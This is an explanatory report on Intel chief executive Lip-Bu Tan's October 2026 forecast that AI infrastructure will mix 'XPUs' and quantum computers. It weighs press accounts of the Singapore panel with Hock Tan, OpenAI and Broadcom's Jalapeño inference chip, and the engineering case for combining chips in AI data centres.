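# Lip-Bu Tan's October 2026 forecast that AI infrastructure will combine "XPUs" and quantum computers

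## What Lip-Bu Tan and Hock Tan said in Singapore

On 12 October 2026, Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the American chipmaker Intel, forecast that AI infrastructure will combine several kinds of chip with quantum computers. He was speaking on a panel in Singapore with Hock Tan, who runs Broadcom, another American chip company. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Lip-Bu Tan called the chips "XPUs" and that neither man thought OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was overvalued. Other outlets covered other parts of the discussion, mostly the supply of chips and money, and a few reported a date for quantum computing.

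AI infrastructure here means the data centres in which companies build and run AI models, including the chips, memory, networks and power supply inside them. The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs operating systems and ordinary programs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many similar calculations at once, and GPUs do most AI computing. GPUs are one kind of accelerator, a chip that does one class of work, such as AI arithmetic, faster than a CPU. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. A token is the unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies price the use of their models by the token. A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer and can be in a combination of 0 and 1, while an ordinary bit is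 always one or the other.

### The speakers and the event

Lip-Bu Tan has led Intel since March 2025, according to his speaker biography for Webex's *Silicon & AI*. Fortune (2025) reported that he comes from Muar in Malaysia and grew up in Singapore, where he studied physics before taking a master's degree in nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He has spent most of his career in venture capital and technology, and was chief executive of Cadence, which sells software for designing chips. He sat briefly on Intel's board and left in mid-2024, reportedly because he disagreed with the strategy of Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive. Hock Tan, who is not related to him, was born in Penang, Malaysia, and has run Broadcom since 2006.

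Intel's main product for data centres is the CPU. Demand for CPUs has risen because AI agents carry out tasks by operating other software, which runs on CPUs. Deutscher (2026), in *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event*, reports that Intel disclosed in September that it could fill only half of its orders. Broadcom sells network processors, which move data between machines, and custom accelerators, each designed for one customer's workloads. Earlier in 2026 it helped design OpenAI's first inference chip. Broadcom calls its custom accelerators XPUs, as does Millward (2026) in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, but Intel uses the term more broadly.

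Both companies therefore have something to gain from a future of mixed chips, since Nvidia leads the market for GPUs. Lip-Bu Tan described a long-term plan along these lines in a podcast interview earlier in the year, which 张 summarises and transcribes in *陈立武：英特尔的目标是“5-10年10倍”，押注先进封装、玻璃基板和人工钻石*. Intel would combine its XPUs with its contract manufacturing business and its packaging technology, which connects several pieces of silicon in one unit, to offer customers chips for their particular workloads. The Singapore forecast roughly describes the market in which that plan would succeed. It therefore needs support from people who are not selling the chips, though Intel's commercial interest is no reason to think it wrong.

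Lip-Bu Tan and Hock Tan spoke on a panel at the first Asia Future Forward Conference held by DBS, a Singapore bank, which had about 700 guests. DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, moderated the panel, which discussed where the next trillion dollars of investment in AI would come from, as Tan and Tan (2026) reported in *'Wasting money, spending tokens'* for Singapore's Business Times. Most of the coverage dealt with investors' concerns and gave much less space to the design of future data centres. Both executives named capital as a likely bottleneck. The most widely repeated line was Hock Tan's comparison of many AI investors to people in a casino, which Osmonbekov (2026) used for the headline *‘They are in a casino’*.

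### The forecast of mixed chips and quantum computers

Besides The Standard, MetroHK, a Hong Kong news site, also reported the forecast. 李 (2026), in *AI晶片需求續強 博通英特爾高層齊稱未見泡沫*, published there at 6:10 p.m. on the day of the panel, summarises it in one sentence: Lip-Bu Tan expects future AI infrastructure to consist of many kinds of chip and quantum computers. The summary uses the ordinary Chinese word for chips where The Standard has "XPUs", so it supports the substance of the forecast, but The Standard is the only source for the wording. The two Hong Kong outlets may also have worked from the same agency copy, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two reporters who attended the panel.

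The OpenAI remark has weaker support. According to 李's headline, neither executive sees a bubble, but that view of the AI industry as a whole does not establish what they think of one company's valuation. 李 also reports Hock Tan's warning that investors understand the industry poorly, which makes a plain "no bubble" hard to take at face value. In Deutscher's account, Hock Tan attributed OpenAI's losses to heavy spending on training and discussed its potential for revenue growth. He may also have commented on its valuation, but Deutscher does not quote him doing so.

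Even if both Hong Kong accounts are exact, the forecast contains very little detail. Lip-Bu Tan did not say in either one how much of the computing or spending would go to CPUs, GPUs, custom accelerators or quantum machines, or when he expects this mix. He also did not name a workload, so it is unclear whether he expects quantum computers to help train models, help run them, or do some other job for the same customers, such as simulating molecules. It is also unclear whether they would be in the same building as the accelerators or elsewhere, with customers reaching them over a network.

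Read literally, the chip half of Lip-Bu Tan's forecast is already true, because data centres today contain CPUs, GPUs and network processors of the kind Broadcom sells. It is a real prediction only if he meant that the balance between them will shift by a particular amount. The quantum half is a real prediction, but it can't be proved wrong because it has no date. He may well have been more specific on stage. There are only press reports and no transcript, so a reader cannot tell what Tan Su Shan asked him, how he qualified his answer, or whether he explained what he counts as an XPU.

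### How long hardware will stay scarce

Lip-Bu Tan was more definite about supply, though the outlets differ slightly on what he said. He expects AI hardware to remain short for another two to three years, according to 新浪网's *英特尔CEO陈立武：未来两到三年AI硬件将持续短缺* (2026), which the portal Sina republished from the Chinese technology site IT Home. Counting from October 2026, the shortage would last until late 2028 or late 2029. 박 (2026), in *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본"*, a Korean report that credits Reuters and Bloomberg among other foreign media, gives the same period for AI chips but adds that he thought growth might slow earlier in memory chips, which hold the data that processors work on.

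A third account, *博通、英特尔CEO警告资金成为AI扩张瓶颈，美股多只半导体股下跌* (郑, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Lip-Bu Tan as saying that the industry is unlikely to slow markedly in the next two to three years, because demand for computing is growing as AI spreads. This differs from predicting a continued shortage, since factories could catch up with orders while the industry keeps growing quickly. Lip-Bu Tan may have made both points, or two reporters may have turned one remark into different claims. The span of two to three years is more reliable because all three accounts include it.

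Hock Tan broke the problem down further and gave dates for several of its parts.

| What is scarce | Forecast | Speaker | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardware in general | Short for two to three more years | Lip-Bu Tan | 新浪网, 박 |
| AI chips | Demand above supply for the next two years | Hock Tan | 李 |
| Memory | Growth may slow before that of other chips | Lip-Bu Tan | 박 |
| Memory | Shortage may be over in a year | Hock Tan | 郑 |
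| Wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips | Shortage may ease in 2028 or 2029 | Hock Tan | 郑 |
| Computing capacity as a whole | Short until 2029 or even 2030 | Hock Tan | 郑 |

Deutscher reports nearly the same dates from Hock Tan and links to a CNBC report for them. She applies the easing in 2028 or 2029 to data centre chips, without mentioning wafers, and says the wider imbalance could persist "into 2030".

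The two executives' forecasts are compatible. Lip-Bu Tan's two to three years from the panel falls in the same period that Hock Tan gave for wafers, and both men singled out memory as the part of the market likely to change first. However, Lip-Bu Tan's memory forecast was about growth, while Hock Tan's was about the end of a shortage, and either could happen without the other. Memory was still scarce at the time of the panel. 新浪网 notes that its price had been climbing for months, and that limited packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for much of the industry, was also holding back supply.

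Hock Tan expects computing to stay short after wafers become easier to get, but the accounts do not explain why. Part of the reason may be that buildings and power will arrive more slowly than chips. Millward reports that on Broadcom's earnings call in early September, Hock Tan told analysts the company could ship significantly more than it was forecasting, and that he wondered whether customers would be able to install the chips on time. Broadcom's forecast took into account the availability of data centre sites as well as uncertain supply. In Singapore, however, he was fairly relaxed about power, which he expects to improve as new infrastructure goes in, according to 郑.

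Both men sell the goods they forecast will be scarce, so they benefit if customers expect a shortage and order early. But both also forecast some relief, which works against that interest. Intel also disclosed that it could fill only half its current orders, which a listed company would be unwise to exaggerate.

Chip shares fell after the panel. 박 reports that on 12 October the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in the United States, lost 2.7 per cent, with Intel down 3.2 per cent and Broadcom 1.9 per cent. During trading in Seoul the next day, SK Hynix was down by more than 7 per cent and Samsung by more than 5. Both make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI servers, so a warning about memory growth concerns them directly. But the panel also included warnings about capital and about returns on AI spending, and 박 attributes the American falls to a mixture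 of worry about AI investment and profit-taking. The share prices are therefore weak evidence of how seriously investors took the remark on memory. 박 points out that neither executive predicted an immediate fall in demand for AI chips.

### Chinese open models

Lip-Bu Tan's best-recorded remarks are about Chinese AI models. AsiaOne's *Intel CEO says Chinese frontier AI model adoption has been 'very fast'* (2026) quotes him calling the performance of models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM "good enough". He said that they have cost less per token and that customers have adopted them very quickly. He called himself a strong believer in open source, which in AI usually means that a developer publishes a model's parameters so that others can download it and run it on their own machines. He added that markets will decide which models suit which uses. *인텔 CEO “딥시크·키미·GLM, 충분히 쓸 만하다”…미국 반도체 수장의 중국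 AI 인정* (송, 2026) reports the comments on cost and adoption in nearly the same terms and credits Reuters, so AsiaOne's text is probably the Reuters story or a version of it.

Deutscher's account is slightly narrower, with the models good enough for many users on a tight budget rather than in general. None of these reports has him giving a price, a user count or a test score, so "good enough" remains an opinion. It is an informed opinion, because he heads a company that supplies a large part of the industry, but only the low price can be checked against published price lists.

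The remark has some bearing on the forecast about chips, though AsiaOne does not report him making the connection. Customers who use a closed model through its developer's service leave the choice of hardware to the developer, but those who download an open model have to choose the hardware themselves, and may settle for a chip that is cheaper or easier to get than a leading GPU. The more customers do this, the more potential buyers a company like Intel has. Cheaper tokens can also raise total demand for computing if people respond by using many more of them, which would help explain how he could welcome low prices and still expect years of scarcity.

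### The date for quantum computing

AsiaOne reports that Lip-Bu Tan said quantum computing could become mainstream in the next three to five years, which means between late 2029 and late 2031. He also said that software would help make efficient use of some of the infrastructure this will require. 송 and 新浪网 give the same span, though 新浪网's wording is a little weaker, with quantum computing moving towards mainstream use in that time. 송 draws on Reuters, AsiaOne probably does too, and 新浪网 names no source for its account of the panel, so the three reports do not amount to separate confirmations.

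"Mainstream" is ambiguous. It could mean that a few industries will pay to use quantum computers, or that an ordinary data centre operator will think of buying one, and the first is far easier to achieve by 2031. He also said only that this "could" happen. How the date compares with the plans of the companies building the machines depends heavily on which meaning he had in mind.

AsiaOne and 新浪网 report the date as part of a remark about quantum computing in general, and neither connects it with AI infrastructure. 李's summary of the forecast that does connect the two gives no date. No outlet reports Lip-Bu Tan as saying that AI data centres will include quantum computers within five years; that claim combines two remarks. He may believe it, but quantum computing could reach the mainstream in chemistry or finance by 2031 and still have no regular place in AI.

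Lip-Bu Tan has a financial interest in the forecast, both personally and through Intel. In late September, according to 新浪网, he disclosed his venture fund's main investments in quantum computing and said that wider adoption would depend on finding the right uses for it. By 30 October, less than three weeks after his comment in Singapore about the role of software, Intel had agreed to buy Classiq, an Israeli quantum software company. Liang (2026), in *Intel CEO sees quantum computing as third pillar*, reported the deal as part of his plans for Intel.

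## What "XPU" means at Intel and at Broadcom

The two chief executives on the Singapore stage use "XPU" differently. Intel uses it for any type of processor, with the X as a variable, while Broadcom uses it for a custom AI accelerator. Lip-Bu Tan's forecast is fairly safe if "XPU" has Intel's meaning and much bolder if it has Broadcom's.

Raja Koduri, then Intel's chief architect, explained XPU to developers in November 2019 as "Scalar+Vector+Matrix+Spatial", according to AnandTech's *Raja Koduri at Intel HPC Devcon Keynote Live Blog*. Each word refers to a style of calculation that suits one kind of chip. A CPU mostly works through single numbers (scalars), a GPU applies the same operation to a whole row of numbers (a vector), and an AI accelerator multiplies grids of numbers (matrices). "Spatial" refers to the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits a customer can rearrange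 after it leaves the factory. A year later Intel used "XPU" for its whole shift from CPUs alone to a mix of CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs and other accelerators. Some engineers also use the word for a single part that contains both a CPU and a GPU. The Next Platform, a trade publication, explains that the X in that usage is also a variable for several kinds of computing.

Analysts of custom chips commonly use "XPU" in Broadcom's sense. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses "XPUs" only for the 2,048 custom accelerators in one of OpenAI's systems and calls the ordinary processors beside them host CPUs.

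If Lip-Bu Tan meant "XPU" in Intel's sense, he forecast that AI data centres will contain many types of processor as well as quantum computers. If he meant it in Broadcom's sense, he forecast custom accelerators and quantum computers, and didn't mention GPUs or CPUs. Intel's sense is likelier. The Standard reports that he described a mix of several kinds of chip, and MetroHK's summary also mentions many kinds, which would be an odd way to describe custom accelerators alone. An Intel chief executive would also have little reason to leave out the CPU. However, he was sitting next to the man who has done most to popularise Broadcom's sense, so without a transcript that sense can't be ruled out.

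### Intel's XPU plans from 2019 to 2025

Mixing chips complicates software because each kind typically needs its own programming tools, so a program for one will not run well on another until someone rewrites it. Intel launched oneAPI on 17 November 2019 to provide a single programming model for CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs and other accelerators. It combined a programming language, libraries of ready-made functions and a low-level interface to the hardware. Intel (2019) promised that developers could drop their separate versions of the same program "without compromising performance". The first test release covered only Intel's own CPUs, integrated graphics and FPGAs, though Koduri also presented tools for converting programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

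Intel scheduled the finished toolkits for December 2020 and by then had endorsements from Microsoft's cloud business and from TensorFlow, a widely used AI programming library. Endorsements are weak evidence of how many developers moved their code, and a customer with years of work in CUDA needed a strong reason to do so.

The 2019 announcement also described Aurora, a supercomputer for Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Each of its nodes would have two Intel CPUs and six Intel GPUs. The original XPU idea was for separate chips like these to share one job and one set of software.

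Falcon Shores was meant to go further by putting a CPU and a GPU in one socket, which normally holds a single processor. Intel (2022) announced it at an investor meeting that February, with a target date of 2024. The company projected more than five times the performance per watt of its platforms at the time, and fivefold gains in computing density, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Smith (2022) explains the reason for combining the two processors in *Intel Goes Full XPU*. A separate GPU has fast memory but not much of it, so a very large scientific dataset has to move in and out in pieces, and these transfers are slow compared with the calculations. A combined chip with one large shared memory would avoid many of them. Intel also planned versions with different proportions of CPU and GPU cores.

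By May 2023 Intel had taken the CPU out of the design. Jeff McVeigh, who ran its supercomputing group, told reporters that his push to integrate the CPU and GPU had been "premature", because the market was changing faster than Intel had expected a year before. According to HPCwire (2023), a stand-alone GPU would let customers use other companies' CPUs and choose how many of each chip to install. The Next Platform's *Intel Downplays Hybrid CPU-GPU Engines, Merges NNP Into GPU* (2023) quotes the same admission. McVeigh objected to fixing the ratio of CPUs to GPUs at the factory. That doesn't count against mixing chips in a data centre, where separate chips make it easier to change the mix when workloads change.

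In January 2025 Intel cancelled Falcon Shores as a product. Fortune (2025) attributes Intel's earlier retreat from the combined chip to AI customers' demand for GPUs. Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025. Intel had been broadly right in 2019 that data centres would need more than CPUs, but Nvidia sold most of the accelerators. Tan's forecast could come true in the same way, with other companies supplying the hardware.

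### What Intel can supply in late 2026

Intel's strongest product for a mixed system is still the server CPU, which it sells in volume and cannot make fast enough. It also has working packaging technology, which it developed for its own products, including the GPUs in Aurora. Its contract manufacturing business is operating but needs more customers. Lip-Bu Tan said he wanted to attract them during a public conversation on 24 October 2026, twelve days after the Singapore panel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Lip-Bu Tan has spoken with Lisa Su about potential collaboration*. He also returned to his idea of making chips for particular customers' workloads. That is still only a plan, and it would put Intel in direct competition with Broadcom.

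The AI GPU is the weakest part of Intel's range. Intel cancelled its planned Rialto Bridge GPU in early 2023 in favour of Falcon Shores, then cancelled that too and turned to another GPU, Jaguar Shores. Customers planning data centres around Intel accelerators have to consider that record when judging any release dates the company now gives.

Peddie (2026), in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reported on 3 December that Lip-Bu Tan hopes to spend 10 to 15 years on a new kind of chip architecture. It might be neuromorphic, meaning that its circuits would work on the model of the brain. Tan's benchmark is the human brain's power use of about 20 watts; an AI rack draws thousands of times more. Such a chip would count as an XPU in Intel's sense, but on his schedule it would take until between 2036 and 2041, at least five years beyond the latest date he gave for quantum computing. It is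 still an ambition, with no product or specification yet.

### How Broadcom and OpenAI made Jalapeño

One example of a custom accelerator is Jalapeño, the inference chip that OpenAI unveiled with Broadcom in June 2026. OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specific expertise, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says Broadcom contributed the chip's physical implementation and the networking, while Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the circuit boards and racks.

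The customer begins with the workload. OpenAI knew from running ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, what its models need from hardware. Inference has two main stages. In prefill, the system reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer token by token, and its speed is usually limited by how fast it can fetch data from memory. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of OpenAI's talk at a chip industry conference in August, reports that the company chose two measures of success, the time until a user receives the last token of an answer and the number of tokens per joule of energy.

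The architecture follows from those measures. Jalapeño's arithmetic units form a grid in which the model's parameters stay in place while the input streams through. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* compares this with Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), another custom accelerator, and notes that not having to move the parameters saves power. OpenAI also divided the memory into slices and put each one close to the processing cores that use it.

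OpenAI chose to use one chip, Jalapeño, for both stages of inference: prefill, which reads the prompt, and decode, which writes the response. Some operators run the stages on separate groups of chips, each suited to its stage. OpenAI decided against this because the balance between the stages changes with the traffic, and chips in the wrong group would sit idle while still drawing power. The system would also have to send each conversation's stored state across the network between stages. So with Jalapeño, an XPU in Broadcom's sense, OpenAI's inference system mixes fewer kinds of chips than it might have otherwise. Shan and colleagues point out that separate groups can still be the better choice where demand is large and predictable.

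The next step is physical design, in which engineers turn the description of the chip's logic into an exact layout of transistors and wires and check that signals arrive on time. Sending the finished design to the factory is called tape-out. OpenAI gives nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about sixteen months because they start from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. Both counts end in November 2025, and either is very fast for a company's first chip. OpenAI used its own models to speed up the work, and the models helped shrink the unit that multiplies matrices by about 10 per cent, which left room for more computing power on the same piece of silicon.

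TSMC makes Jalapeño on a 3-nanometre process. OpenAI ran models on the first version in early 2026, and by August TSMC was making a revised version that delivers roughly 25 per cent more performance per watt. OpenAI published these specifications at the August conference.

| Feature | Jalapeño |
|---|---|
| Peak computing speed | 13.4 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers |
| Memory | 216 GiB of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory |
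| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 terabytes a second |
| Power rating | 700 watts |
| Chips in one rack | 128 |
| Chips in the largest connected system | 2,048 |

Shan and colleagues describe a pair of racks in which 128 Jalapeño accelerators work with 32 CPUs, and Broadcom's Tomahawk switch chips carry data between the accelerators. This mix of chips broadly fits Lip-Bu Tan's forecast, but the CPUs, the part of the system Intel is best placed to supply, come from AMD.

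OpenAI plans to begin deployment by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects a limited number of systems this year and more in 2027, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the planned output at the end of 2027. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reports that OpenAI has also been in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre that it will lease from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. A pair of racks draws about 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power at most about 240,000 chips, and fewer if some of that power is used for cooling.

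OpenAI's approach to software is nearly the opposite of oneAPI's. It writes code specifically for Jalapeño and has Codex do much of the tuning. Within two months, the team had three outside models running at high performance, none of which had been in the original production plan. For some of the most demanding parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code written by human experts. Shan and colleagues think Jalapeño's success would undermine the industry's long search for a universal programming model. If they are right, mixing chips will become cheaper without anything like oneAPI, because AI can rewrite the code for each new chip. That would make the forecast more likely to come true and weaken Nvidia's hold on customers who have built all their software on CUDA.

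### How Jalapeño compares with Nvidia's chips

Nusca (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Broadcom’s AI chip has a name* that when OpenAI unveiled the chip in June, Hock Tan rated it as good as Google's TPUs or Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia chips. The August results were better than his rating suggested. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with two Blackwell systems, the GB200 and GB300, on InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, whose staff watched the tests in OpenAI's lab.

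| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's peak output per kilowatt, relative to Nvidia's | Time to complete a response, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 and 1.80 seconds |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 and 5.99 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 and 5.31 seconds |

OpenAI also reports gains of 54 to 104 times, but only at the Nvidia system's top speed per user, where that system does very little work per kilowatt. The figures in the table are a better guide to ordinary use.

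The comparison depends on measuring by power. A GB300 is rated at 1,400 watts, twice as much as Jalapeño, and processes more tokens per chip package. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts the GB300's lead at 20 to 25 per cent. Power is still the right measure for OpenAI, because electricity limits its data centres more than money or floor space does. A company with spare power and a shortage of chips might reasonably prefer the GB300.

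Nvidia's chips can also use a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Neither chip used it for the results in the table. When OpenAI compared Jalapeño without the technique to a GB300 with it on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead fell to about 1.5 times in output per kilowatt and 2.2 times in response time. OpenAI expects a large further gain once Jalapeño uses the technique too.

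Shan and colleagues think Blackwell is the wrong chip to compare with Jalapeño, because Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and were starting to reach customers in August. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in the results Nvidia published in July, and the two were about level on tokens per dollar. The test was fairly easy, with one prompt of about 8,000 tokens and one answer of about 1,000. Agents handle long exchanges with many steps, which strain memory and networking more. Jalapeño's results on that kind of test will matter more for the products OpenAI has in mind.

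OpenAI plans to use a mix of chips even though its custom accelerator, Jalapeño, is very good. Jalapeño handles only inference, so OpenAI still needs other chips for training. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, told Axios that Nvidia and AMD remain suppliers. TechInsights expects OpenAI to run new and heavily used models on Jalapeño where the savings are greatest, and to leave existing services on their current hardware.

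### Broadcom's forecast for AI chips

In September 2026, Broadcom raised its forecast of AI chip revenue for the fiscal year ending in October 2027 from just over $100 billion to about $115 billion, and forecast roughly $230 billion for the year after, according to Reuters (2026). Its AI chip sales in the quarter that ended in early August were $16.7 billion, more than three times those of a year earlier. Hock Tan said that Broadcom had secured enough supply to meet the 2027 forecast.

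These figures include networking chips as well as custom accelerators (The Star, *Broadcom forecasts explosive AI chip growth*, 2026), so they overstate sales of XPUs in Broadcom's own sense. They also depend on very few buyers. Hock Tan counts six customers for custom chips and expects four of them to be "huge". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, should overtake Google as the largest in 2027, with OpenAI second. The deployments he foresees through 2028 include more than 10 gigawatts for Anthropic, over 5 for OpenAI and 3 for Meta. A delay at Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore substantially reduce the forecast.

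The growth is good evidence that custom accelerators will make up a larger part of AI infrastructure, but weaker evidence that they will displace GPUs, because Broadcom's customers are buying them largely to supplement their Nvidia chips. Marvell, a chip designer that competes with Broadcom, announced a deal in August to help make custom chips for Google, so custom accelerators could keep spreading even if Broadcom loses market share.

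## Why AI data centres use several kinds of chip

A single request to an AI agent involves several kinds of work, and no single chip does them all well at a reasonable price. This is the engineering case for combining chips, as Lip-Bu Tan forecasts. The case is strongest for pairing CPUs with accelerators, because agents need CPUs to run their tools. It is weaker for mixing different accelerators, because each extra kind needs its own software, means moving more data and adds capacity that can sit idle.

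### One request to a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. When the request reaches a server, a CPU turns the text into tokens and queues it for an accelerator. This step is usually quick, but it can make up much of the delay when the other steps are fast. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of a 32-billion-parameter model in which this step took up to 49 per cent of the wait for the first token. That system had saved its work on the earlier part of the prompt, so the accelerator had little left to do.

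In the next stage, prefill, the accelerator stores intermediate results for each token of the prompt in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again. In decode, each new token depends on the one before it, and the accelerator has to read the model's parameters and the conversation's cache from memory again for each one.

A chatbot's work ends once it has produced its reply, but an agent's output may be a command, such as one that runs the project's tests. A CPU carries out the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. The result goes back to the accelerator as more prompt text, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops trying. While a tool runs, the operator can leave the conversation's cache in the accelerator's expensive memory, move it to cheaper memory beside the CPU, or delete it and redo the prefill afterwards.

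| Step | What usually limits it | Hardware that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning text into tokens, queueing | CPU speed | CPU |
| Prefill | Arithmetic | Accelerator with a lot of arithmetic; cheaper memory may be enough |
| Moving the cache between chips | Network bandwidth | Network processors and fast links |
| Decode | Memory bandwidth and capacity | Accelerator with high-bandwidth memory |
| Tool calls | CPU cores, disk, or a reply from a website | CPU |

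### The roofline rule

A chip can run short of arithmetic or of data to do arithmetic on. Engineers estimate which will happen with the roofline rule:

Attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of calculations a program does on each byte it fetches from memory. The program's maximum speed rises with this number until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat.

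Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters runs on a chip with 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a peak of 4,500 trillion operations a second. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 70 gigabytes. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion operations.

When the chip decodes for one user, it reads all 70 gigabytes for every token, which takes 8.75 milliseconds. The user therefore gets at most about 114 tokens a second. At that speed the chip does 16 trillion operations a second, about 0.4 per cent of its peak. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the user's speed, but doubling the chip's peak arithmetic rate would not increase it.

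Prefill, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 280 trillion operations, which take about 62 milliseconds. The chip reads the parameters only once for all 2,000 tokens, which takes about 9 milliseconds. Faster arithmetic would therefore speed up prefill, and the chip could do the same work with much less bandwidth.

The chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its bandwidth is about 560 operations per byte, the point where its two limits meet. Each token takes two operations per parameter, so the chip reaches that point when it processes about 280 tokens together. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives a similar threshold of about 256 tokens for the H100, an Nvidia GPU two generations older than Rubin, and estimates that decoding uses less than 0.2 per cent of the H100's arithmetic capacity.

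These figures are upper limits. They leave out the cache and the extra arithmetic that long prompts require, and real programs don't reach a chip's peak. But the two stages differ too much for these corrections to close the gap. The threshold matters particularly for agents. If a tool returns 100 tokens and the rest of the conversation is already in the cache, the new prefill is too short to use all of the chip's arithmetic capacity unless the chip processes other users' prompts at the same time.

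### How serving many users changes the result

Decoding for one user leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, so operators decode for many users together, which is called batching. The chip reads the parameters once and produces one token for each user. If the parameters were all it had to read, 32 users would each still get 114 tokens a second, and total output would rise 32-fold. At about 280 users, the chip would reach its arithmetic limit, producing about 32,000 tokens a second in total. Batching enough users would remove most of the difference between prefill and decode, and much of the reason to use different chips for them.

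The caches prevent this because each conversation has its own, so the chip can't share the reading of a cache among users as it does with the parameters. If each cache takes up 1 gigabyte and the chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, there is room for 130 conversations beside the model.

| Users at once | Tokens a second for each user | Total tokens a second | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
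| 1 | 113 | 113 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 78 | 2,510 | 8% |
| 130 | 40 | 5,200 | 16% |

A larger memory would raise total output to at most 8,000 tokens a second, about a quarter of the chip's arithmetic limit, because the chip would have to read a gigabyte of cache for every token however many users it served. This ceiling would be higher with shorter conversations or models that store less per token.

Batching therefore weakens the case for a special decode chip when conversations are short, as in simple chat. The case is stronger for agents, which tend to build up long conversations full of files and test results. The table also shows that operators must choose between total output and speed. Going from 32 to 130 users more than doubles the operator's output, but each user waits about twice as long for an answer.

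### Splitting prefill and decode between chips

The two stages also interfere with each other when they share a chip. In the example, a new 2,000-token prompt would occupy the chip for 62 milliseconds, while 130 other users are each due a token every 25 milliseconds. Operators can reduce the disruption by splitting the prompt into pieces, or they can give each stage its own group of chips, which is called disaggregation.

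*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) credits a system called DistServe with formalising this approach. DistServe scaled the two groups of GPUs independently, and the cluster completed substantially more requests within its time limits. According to *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), the industry has already adopted the split. But the two groups can consist of identical GPUs, so this adoption does not prove that operators are mixing different kinds of accelerator.

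Mixing them would allow a further saving, because a chip for one stage can leave out hardware that only the other needs. *SPAD* (2025) designs one chip for each stage and estimates the saving by comparing simulations of both with a model of the H100.

| | Prefill chip | Decode chip |
|---|---|---|
| Main differences from the H100 | About twice the matrix arithmetic; cheaper GDDR7 memory | Less arithmetic and smaller on-chip caches |
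| Saving | 52% of hardware cost | 36% of silicon area and 28% of rated power |
| Performance | Can be slightly slower at 256 tokens or fewer, or on prompts of 12,288 or more | 97% of the H100's decode speed on average; can be slower at 256 users or more |

Most of the prefill chip's saving comes from its cheaper memory. As the roofline rule predicts, prefill can mostly do without expensive high-bandwidth memory. However, the chip can lose to the H100 on very long prompts and on short additions to them, and agents often produce both. These results are for simulated chips, and a company would still have to pay to design and manufacture two products instead of one.

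Existing accelerators show similar differences. *PDD* (2026) compares chips from several unnamed vendors with the H100, one stage at a time. On the Chinese model GLM5, chip A reached 56.7 per cent of the H100's speed in prefill and 38.7 per cent in decode. On an older version of the model, chip C was relatively faster in decode, reaching 56.4 per cent of the H100's speed compared with 41.7 per cent in prefill. Chip E reached about 81 per cent in prefill on GLM5 and was far faster than the H100 in decode.

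Chips A and C are slower than the H100 at both stages, but pairing either with an H100 works slightly better if it specialises in the stage at which it is less far behind. Suppose an H100 would spend equal time on prefill and decode for a given workload. If an H100 and chip A both handle whole requests, together they do the work of 1.46 H100s. If chip A does only prefill, and the H100 does all the decoding and the remaining prefill, they do the work of 1.57, a gain of about 7 per cent. The same calculation for chip C gives about 6 per cent. Both figures assume perfect scheduling and no data-transfer overhead, so much of the gain could disappear in practice. A lopsided chip like E offers a considerably larger gain.

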